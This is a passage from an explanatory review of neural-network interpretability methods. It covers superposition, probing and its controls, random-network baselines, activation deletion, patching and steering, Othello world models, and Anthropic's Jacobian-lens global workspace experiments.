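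Llama-3.1-8B illustrates why features are under more pressure to overlap in the residual stream than among the MLP neurons. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the model's 32 layers have 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and every neuron writes to the stream along its own fixed direction. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap, even if each neuron responds to only one feature. The stream also has no preferred axes, so there is little reason to look for features in its individual coordinates, whereas the neurons do have preferred axes and it is reasonable to look for features in individual neurons.

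Linsefors's position fits the evidence better than the extreme ones, although her reasons are mostly about what would be efficient, and training doesn't always find the efficient solution. Anthropic's researchers were still describing neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described a further problem. Even if the parts at both ends of a connection each represent a single feature, the connection has to pass through the crowded residual stream. Two parts can then appear strongly connected because their directions overlap, even if they are never active together and the connection does nothing useful. So someone could be right that neurons are the carriers and still misread what the network does with them.

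### Experiments that would separate the candidates

Cammarata's comparison of model sizes could distinguish between these views better than more labelled examples could, but it needs repeating on language models. Researchers could train the same design at several widths and have judges who don't know the width decide whether the things each neuron responds to are related. If neurons in narrow models respond to broader groups of related things, that favours neurons as carriers. If they respond to unrelated things that separate into different neurons as the model widens, that favours superposition.

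Descriptions of single neurons may also fail to predict what the neurons do in combination. Suppose one neuron is described as adding "water" and another as adding "boat". If switching off both has roughly the effect that the two descriptions predict, separate neurons are adequate carriers. If it regularly has an effect that neither description suggests, the carrier is more likely to be the pair, or a direction to which both contribute. The same test applies to dictionary entries. Hewitt's vectors show why we can't assume the outcome, since their sum has a different effect from either vector alone.

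The candidates should also be compared on equal terms. Neurons have an advantage in stability because a trained network has only one set of them, while anyone can train a new dictionary. Their stability should therefore be judged by comparing neurons across separately trained networks. Dictionaries have the advantage of more items to choose from. A fair test would give each method the same number of active items per token and descriptions of the same length, and would express the loss as an equivalent amount of lost training, as Bushnaq suggests. It would also test the descriptions on near misses, such as a lake with no boat on it or a boat on a trailer in a dry car park.

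## Information that can be read out of a layer

The usual evidence that a layer represents a property comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. Carrying this information is one condition for being a representation, but pixels and the activations of untrained networks often meet it too.

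### Training and scoring a probe

To probe the boat classifier for water, a researcher might collect 2,000 photographs, half of them with water, and label each one accordingly. She runs them through the trained network without changing its weights, and saves one layer's activation h for each photograph. She then fits a new classifier to 1,600 of these vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

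p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the predicted probability of water, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned in training. Finally, she tests the probe on the other 400 photographs. The weights w are a direction in activation space, so training a probe is also one way to find a water direction.

A researcher who probes every layer and reports the best one needs extra data to choose that layer. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks that analyse brain-wave recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the best result by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in one case.

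The score can be an accuracy, here compared with the 50% that guessing would achieve, or an amount of information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the fact that a probe's errors put a lower limit on the mutual information between the property Z and the activation:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

L is the probe's average loss in bits, where the loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For a probe that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, this limit is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example. A bad probe has a high loss and so gives a low limit, even if the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

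A high score on new photographs shows that the activations differ systematically between photographs with and without water, in a way this kind of probe can detect.

### Why a layer cannot add information

The network computes h from the pixels x and nothing else, so anyone who has the pixels can work out h, and being told h adds nothing to what they know about water. In symbols,

I(Z; x) = I(Z; x, h) = I(Z; h) + I(Z; x | h) ≥ I(Z; h)

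The term I(Z; x | h) is the information about water that the pixels contain beyond what h contains. It cannot be negative, so the layer contains at most as much information about water as the photograph does. This result is called the data processing inequality. A high score for the water direction therefore can't be a sign that the network added information about water.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that we would learn about language, not about BERT, from a perfect probe. BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before training a probe.

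An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues suggests that real probes' estimates of information partly reflect how hard the information is to extract. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Since BERT's activation identifies the word, it can't carry less information than the word's fastText vector. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, by 4.2% in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited number of examples. They call for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction" but do not attempt one.

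### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed an account of this kind a few weeks earlier. They define information relative to a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve without seeing h, and H_V(Z | h) is the lowest that any can achieve after seeing it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a more limited V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, but readers who can't break the code can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

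The exclusive-or network from the 1980s gives an exact example. Suppose each of two inputs is on half the time, independently, and Z is whether exactly one is on. The inputs determine Z, so they carry 1 bit about it. However, a linear probe on the inputs can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, so the usable information is zero. The hidden unit u, which comes on only when both inputs are on, adds no mutual information, because the inputs determine it. But a linear probe that also takes u as input can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2u, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

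The same can happen with the water direction. If the best linear probe is right 60% of the time from the pixels and 90% of the time from a middle layer, and its confidence matches its accuracy, then the information usable by linear probes rises from 0.03 to 0.53 bits. The layer contains no information about water that the photograph lacks, so an accurate report would say that the layer makes water easier to read.

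Unlike mutual information, usable information can be asymmetric. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the amount from h to Z can differ from the amount from Z to h. Even so, tree rings still carry usable information about rainfall.

The amount of information that can be read out depends on which readers V includes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation, was right 87.98% of the time. It scored only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so it probably wasn't computing the answers itself. A researcher who used only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the activations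 contain almost no information about the answer.

For questions about representation, a probe should stand in for the rest of the network. The attention probe is the more realistic substitute here because the later layers of a transformer also use attention, but nobody has shown that either probe extracts information from the activations as those layers do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid a sharp choice between simple and complex probes. They count the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself. Information that takes a large probe or many examples to extract then counts as less accessible.

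### Controls with random labels

A powerful probe might score well because it has learned the task itself. To find out how much a probe can learn by memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with random labels. Their real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Boat" might be a verb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

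| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of how ELMo arranges information. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

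Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is a large part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic problem. It tests a probe that looked highly selective by other measures, yet scored 74.48% on random tags. The control assumes that activations cannot carry information about random labels, but they do, because the labels depend on the word and the activation usually identifies the word. A probe's score on random labels therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe.

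Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes, but it doesn't support much more than that. If selectivity is high, it is safer to say that the property is easier to read from the layer than an arbitrary set of labels is. Barez and colleagues go further, writing that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The difference in accuracy can be large. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes of small networks trained on a bracket-matching task were 100% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 24%, no better than the baseline.

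More recent controls often target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into a run where it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so that position still predicts the label but nothing else does. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

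The same design would work for the water direction. In the training photographs, water usually appears with boats, so a "water" probe may be detecting boats. A researcher could shuffle the water labels among the boat photographs, and separately among the car photographs. A probe that only detected boats would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Untrained networks that pass the tests

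Another control keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Alain and Bengio found early on that probes could read handwritten digits from an untrained network, and other interpretability methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects examples. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. In neural networks, heatmaps of important pixels can stay plausible after someone randomises the weights. Methods for finding circuits or matching a network to an algorithm can also produce explanations of random networks.

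Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with 100 copies is about 0.01.

They applied the test to probes that predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Every layer beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. They also reproduced a well-known result in which a linear probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. For the small model Pythia-160m, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation using the vectors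 that enter the first layer, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but most of the location information the probe could read was present before the first layer.

However, those input vectors were also learned during training. Randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers improved on the vectors, but it doesn't show whether the model learned geography during training. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which kind of randomised network they used.

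Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted dictionaries to trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled dictionary entry, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated the entry. In many settings, the scores for these judgements were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that the word no longer had a consistent vector.

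The entries differed between trained and untrained networks. One entry from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had descriptions that fitted well. Heap and colleagues measured this range directly and found that it separated trained from random networks, which the usual scores had failed to do.

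In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used ordinary trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions had to stay within about 37° of where they started. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the features. Good reconstruction and readable entries are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

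### Why a positive result need not be an error

A random network is not like a dead salmon in one important respect. The salmon's brain had no information about the photographs, whereas the random network's activations really do carry information about its input. If the input vector is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are present in the same amounts, but along new directions. Ordinary networks also apply a non-linear function, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments the structure remained afterwards and sometimes became easier to find. In the boat example, random filters would still respond differently to smooth blue areas and to grey asphalt. Finding water with a probe in an untrained boat classifier would therefore show that the information is there, but not that the network had learned anything about water.

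The useful measure is therefore how much better the probe does on the trained network than on an untrained one. This gap can be large. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in three language models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 when trained and 0.608 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.763 and 0.603, and Mistral 7B scored 0.844 and 0.679. The random networks scored above chance because of similarities between the words' input vectors.

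Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, used a more demanding comparison. They studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, each of which takes a position and a time and outputs a quantity such as a fluid's speed. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, a model of fluid flow, a linear probe of the last hidden layer accounted for 66% of the variation in the equation's diffusion term. For 95% of the comparison networks, the figure was below 8%. (The abstract gives a wider gap for Burgers' equation, 99% against 15%.) Some of the comparison networks were trained on other equations, so training in general can't fully explain the gap. Patil and colleagues explain that shuffled labels would have been a poor control because shuffling destroys the smoothness of a physical quantity, and almost any network can reproduce a smooth quantity better than a jumbled one.

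In other cases, there is little or no gap between trained and untrained networks. Jeon and colleagues found that for half of the brain-wave models, untrained networks matched or beat trained ones at recognising sleep stages and emotions. Their own model's score for detecting imagined movements peaked at 0.708 at an early stage and fell to 0.507, almost exactly chance, by the output. Its untrained copy showed the same early peak.

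Training can make a property harder to read out of a layer. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compares random networks with networks trained on partly wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, classifiers built on the trained networks' activations did better than those built on the random networks' activations. When 80% were wrong, the classifiers built on the random networks' activations sometimes did better. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used probes to locate where in a list researchers had added a vector to a model's activations. At a distance of 256 from the list, probes of the trained model scored about 14% when the added vector was strong. This was roughly their score with no added vector, and worse than that of probes of random networks.

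These reversals make sense, because a random network passes on whatever it receives, while training can lead a network to discard what its task doesn't need. When the gap is small, the probe's success is not evidence that the trained network represents the property, though the network may still do so. A large gap is good evidence that training made the property easier to read. That might have happened because the network relies on the property, or as a by-product of learning something correlated with it, such as boats when the property is water.

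### What a readable property establishes

Dretske, Shea, Harding and Yetman all require a representation to carry information about what it represents, so on their accounts a layer that carried no information about water would not represent water. Millikan's account is somewhat more permissive. Even on the stricter accounts, a representation doesn't have to be detectable by a linear probe. The DeepSeek-R1 probes show how much a linear probe can miss, so a probe's failure counts against a representation only to the extent that the probe can read what the later layers can.

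Almost no account of representation treats readable information as sufficient for representation. An account that equated content with correlation would, but it would make errors such as the frog's impossible. Méloux and colleagues describe the mistake behind treating it as sufficient as measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. In their example, a researcher shows that a concept is linearly readable and reports that the network computes it. Comparison with an untrained network narrows the gap between measurement and claim by showing what training contributed, but it doesn't test what the network does with the information.

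## Whether the network uses what can be read out

Researchers test whether a network meets the philosophers' condition of use by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether its answer changes.

### Deleting, patching and adding

The water direction is again d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The harbour's activation is h = (2, 0, 1), and its projection on d is 2.0. The street scene's activation is (0, 3, 0.5), and its projection is 0.4. Suppose the classifier scores photographs with the weights (0.8, −1, −0.6) and labels a photograph "boat" when the score is positive. The harbour scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 and the street scene scores −3.3, so the classifier is right about both.

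Deletion removes the activation's whole projection on d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The harbour's activation becomes (0.8, 0, −0.6). Its projection on the water direction is now zero, but its score is still 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0. No photograph's score changes, because the classifier's weights are perpendicular to d. A probe can therefore easily read water from this layer using a direction that has no effect on the classifier's output.

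With the weights (1, −1, 0), the harbour scores 2, and deleting the direction lowers the score to 0.8. The direction now contributes to the score, although the answer is still "boat" without it.

In a deeper network, a deletion that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which behaviour survives a deletion because other pathways compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. The deleted component may therefore have been producing the behaviour before it was removed.

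Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, h*. Along a single direction,

h′ = h + (h* · d − h · d)d

Replacing the harbour photograph's projection onto d with the street photograph's, which is 0.4, lowers the second classifier's score from 2 to 1.04. This shows that the difference between the two photographs along d contributes to the difference in their scores. Patching a whole layer shows much less, because when each layer feeds only the next, it always produces the other photograph's answer.

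Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αd. With the second classifier, each unit of α adds 0.6 to the score, so the street scene is labelled "boat" once α exceeds 5, which is two and a half times the harbour's projection. Steering shows that the later layers can respond to a direction, but they may respond very little to the amounts found in real photographs.

### Information that language models carry without using

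Deleting one direction rarely removes a property. After the deletion above, the harbour is at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and the street at (−0.24, 3, 0.18), so a new probe could still separate them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated both steps with new probes until linear probes could no longer detect the property. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

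Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations damaged its predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end did almost no harm, even though probes could predict these boundaries accurately. They concluded that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property does not show whether the model uses that property.

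Deletion experiments are more informative when the deletion leaves performance intact than when it harms it. In photographs where water usually appears with boats, deleting every direction that predicts water would also delete much of what identifies a boat, so the classifier would fail to recognize boats even if it had never used water. This correlation can't explain why a deletion is harmless, though a later non-linear layer might still recover information that linear probes no longer find.

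The same gap appears in recent models. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined models that name the emotion in a recording. It replaced part of one recording's activation with the corresponding part from another, and compared the effect with that of a random replacement. Replacing the part along the directions that the model's last step reads changed the answer more often than the random replacement did in all ten conditions, by up to 36 percentage points. Emotion information outside those directions was also readable, but replacing it never raised the rate of change by more than about 2 points. In the one condition examined layer by layer, this information had the most influence in the middle layers.

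*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a model that chooses actions. A probe of the activations during its last few words of reasoning predicted how settled the choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Reasoning length alone gave 0.64, so a good part of the probe's success may not depend on any special internal state. Steering, transplanting and deleting activations did not reliably produce the intended action. The paper notes that the experiments covered only some layers and directions, and that no direction was known to work in this model. Without such a positive control, the failures might be due to the method.

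Random directions can also be too weak a comparison. In a large layer, a random direction mostly points where activations hardly vary, so almost any meaningful direction will outperform it. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies models judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, drew its random directions from the 20 dimensions along which activations varied most within each class. It also joined the early layers of a model from one stage of training to the late layers from another, to distinguish a change in the information a model carries from a change in how its later layers read it. The paper attributes an effect of post-training to the latter.

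### Editing an Othello board

The classic case in which a network does seem to use the information comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A player flips the opponent's discs by enclosing a row of them between two of their own. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on game transcripts to predict a legal next move. The transcripts contained only lists of moves, each encoded as one of 60 tokens, with no rules or description of the board. Most of the training games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn.

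Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% on a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used the board state that the probe decoded, it should have predicted the legal moves on the altered board.

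After the edit, the network's predictions almost exactly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the average difference fell from 2.68 moves to 0.12. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised transcripts could not explain that result, because no transcript leads to such a board.

The need for a non-linear probe weakened the evidence, since a flexible probe can do some of the calculation itself. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the need arose from labelling the discs by colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe reads this almost perfectly. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs"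 on the next. Whether a disc is black is therefore an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and which colour is to move, which a linear probe cannot compute. Once the discs were labelled by player, adding a vector to the network's activations was enough to change the board state it recorded.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven language models of different designs and found that they learned similar board features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small network, but similar features do not by themselves show that every model uses them. Othello is also a favourable case, because the board has only 64 squares and researchers knew exactly what to look for.

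### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have no list of the states a large language model might represent, as they do for the squares of a game board. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a general way to find states that a model uses, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with directions that tend to make the model produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

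Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for the effect of each number in the early vector on each number in the final one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

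J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this average in place of all the later layers and then applies the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the usual rescaling, W_U holds the weight vector for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, the formula is the logit lens. Suppose the weight vector for "boat" is (1, 0), but an earlier layer stores the same information along (0, 1), and later layers usually convert it to (1, 0). For an early activation of (0, 3), the logit lens gives "boat" a score of 0. The average Jacobian swaps the two entries, so the J-lens gives "boat" a score of 3.

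Averaging across prompts favors directions that make "boat" more likely in many contexts over those that do so in only one sentence. The result is one direction for each token at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream beyond what random directions would explain.

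The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that such a workspace should have. Its contents should be available for verbal report, respond to instructions, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, serve many different tasks, and be unnecessary for routine processing. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

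### Swapping and suppressing words

In a test of verbal report in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model to choose a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "soccer" before the model answered. This readout might have tracked the answer without affecting it, which the paper compares to a scoreboard tracking a game. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the amounts of the soccer and rugby directions in the activation and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "rugby".

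The lens selects directions that affect words, so a link with verbal report is partly built in. Tests of reasoning give stronger evidence. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

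Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model has "spider" before it has computed the answer. If the spider direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also checked whether other directions would have worked as well. They derived vectors for each concept without using the lens, split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming experiment and about 10% to 15% in the reasoning experiment.

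| What the researchers swapped | Chosen item: new word in top five | Hidden step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder affects these answers mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. So a small part of what a probe would find about a concept accounts for nearly all of the effect on these answers.

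Instructions also changed what appeared in the lens. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Telling the model to ignore something made that thing appear less but did not remove it.

One test of flexible use was to apply the same swap to different questions. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to ones that fit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They also succeeded less often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small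 numbers elsewhere, or its directions for them may differ from its directions for the number words.

The Spanish experiment bears most directly on whether the model uses what can be read out. Given a passage in Spanish, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping Spanish for French changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers in the first two tasks on nearly every trial and hardly affected the other two.

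So the model can use the same readable state for one task and not for another, and a claim that it uses its representation of Spanish is incomplete unless the task is specified. Continuing in Spanish must depend on some information about the language, but that information reaches the output by another route. In a related test, the model was asked for the length of a line and said 46. A swap that moved numbers in the forties into the sixties changed this answer to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its own lines, and no numbers appeared in the lens during that task.

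In the suppression experiment, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage, but on summarising, translating and writing sonnets it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

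Another suppression experiment shows that a state's role can vary with depth. The researchers gave the model a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, deleting the France direction in early workspace layers barely affected naming the country, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Deleting it in later layers made the word less likely under both instructions.

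### How far the Jacobian lens results reach

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It produces an unordered list, which may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some lists make no sense to a reader. The lens finds little in roughly the first third of the model, either because there is little of this kind to find or because the average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and do not know how information enters it.

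Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, finds the case for some shared store of intermediate results compelling. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but could not reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because they made errors or because the model was weaker. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus one for capital cities, the model could reach "Paris" without first computing "France". The depth comparison is evidence against this shortcut in Claude, but the Qwen experiment provides no such evidence for Qwen.

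*J-Space* (2026), an article by an independent writer, applied the lens to the spider question on the small model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, before words for body parts replaced it. The article repeated the reading but not the swap. On GPT-2, a much older model, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Fitting the lens on 30 sequences and then 150 gave almost the same result. Too little data is probably not the reason, since Nanda reports that 10 prompts are nearly as good as 1,000. Perhaps small models have no such workspace, which Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

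The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, regard the J-space as having what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "clout", meaning influence over many other processes. They also point out that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections in the brain, whereas the J-space is a set of directions through the same units that carry everything else. Patterns across units therefore carry the J-space, whatever may be true of individual neurons inside the MLPs.

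Dehaene and Naccache were also struck by how "spiky" the J-space is, with a few words scoring far above the rest. They would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they fed the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This suggests that the later layers work with something like separate items, though a state can be discrete without representing anything.

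### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can change a network's answer for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes one way this happens. Suppose a layer has two units. The first measures water, with a value of 2 for a harbour and 0 for a street, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second has an outgoing weight of 1 but stays at 0 for every photograph. A researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two units. The harbour's projection onto this direction is 1.41 and the street's is 0, so giving the street the harbour's projection changes its activations to (1, 1) and raises the score from 0 to 1.

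This result wrongly suggests that the network uses this direction to detect water. The difference in projection came from a unit that affects nothing, and the change in score came from a unit that is normally dormant. Replacing the street's whole activation with the harbour's, (2, 0), leaves the score at 0, which exposes the mistake. Makelov and colleagues show that the same illusion can arise when researchers patch several directions at once.

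Defenders of patching can reply that this objection applies to almost any feature spread over many units, because a researcher can nearly always split such a feature's direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they read. The split is evidence of an illusion only if the part they read does not vary with the feature on ordinary inputs. This reply is fair, and researchers can measure whether that part varies. In the example, the second unit never varies, so the patch was misleading.

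A simpler problem with deletion is that it can create activations the network could never produce. It turned the harbour's activation into (0.8, 0, −0.6), but a ReLU unit cannot output −0.6. Later layers were not trained on such values, so a changed answer might only show that they malfunctioned. Patching along a direction does not always avoid this, because giving the harbour the street's projection produces (1.04, 0, −0.28). Nanda adds that errors in the direction matter more when researchers change activations along it than when they only read from it. Deleting an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept, and subtracting more of it to compensate also adds more of the error.

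Researchers can compare the effect with that of deleting random directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did for suppression. A better safeguard is to predict a specific new answer. Damage might easily stop a model from answering 8, but with so many possible wrong answers, it is unlikely to produce 6 exactly when the researcher has substituted an ant. The edited Othello boards are even harder to explain as damage, because a damaged network would be very unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves for a position that cannot occur.

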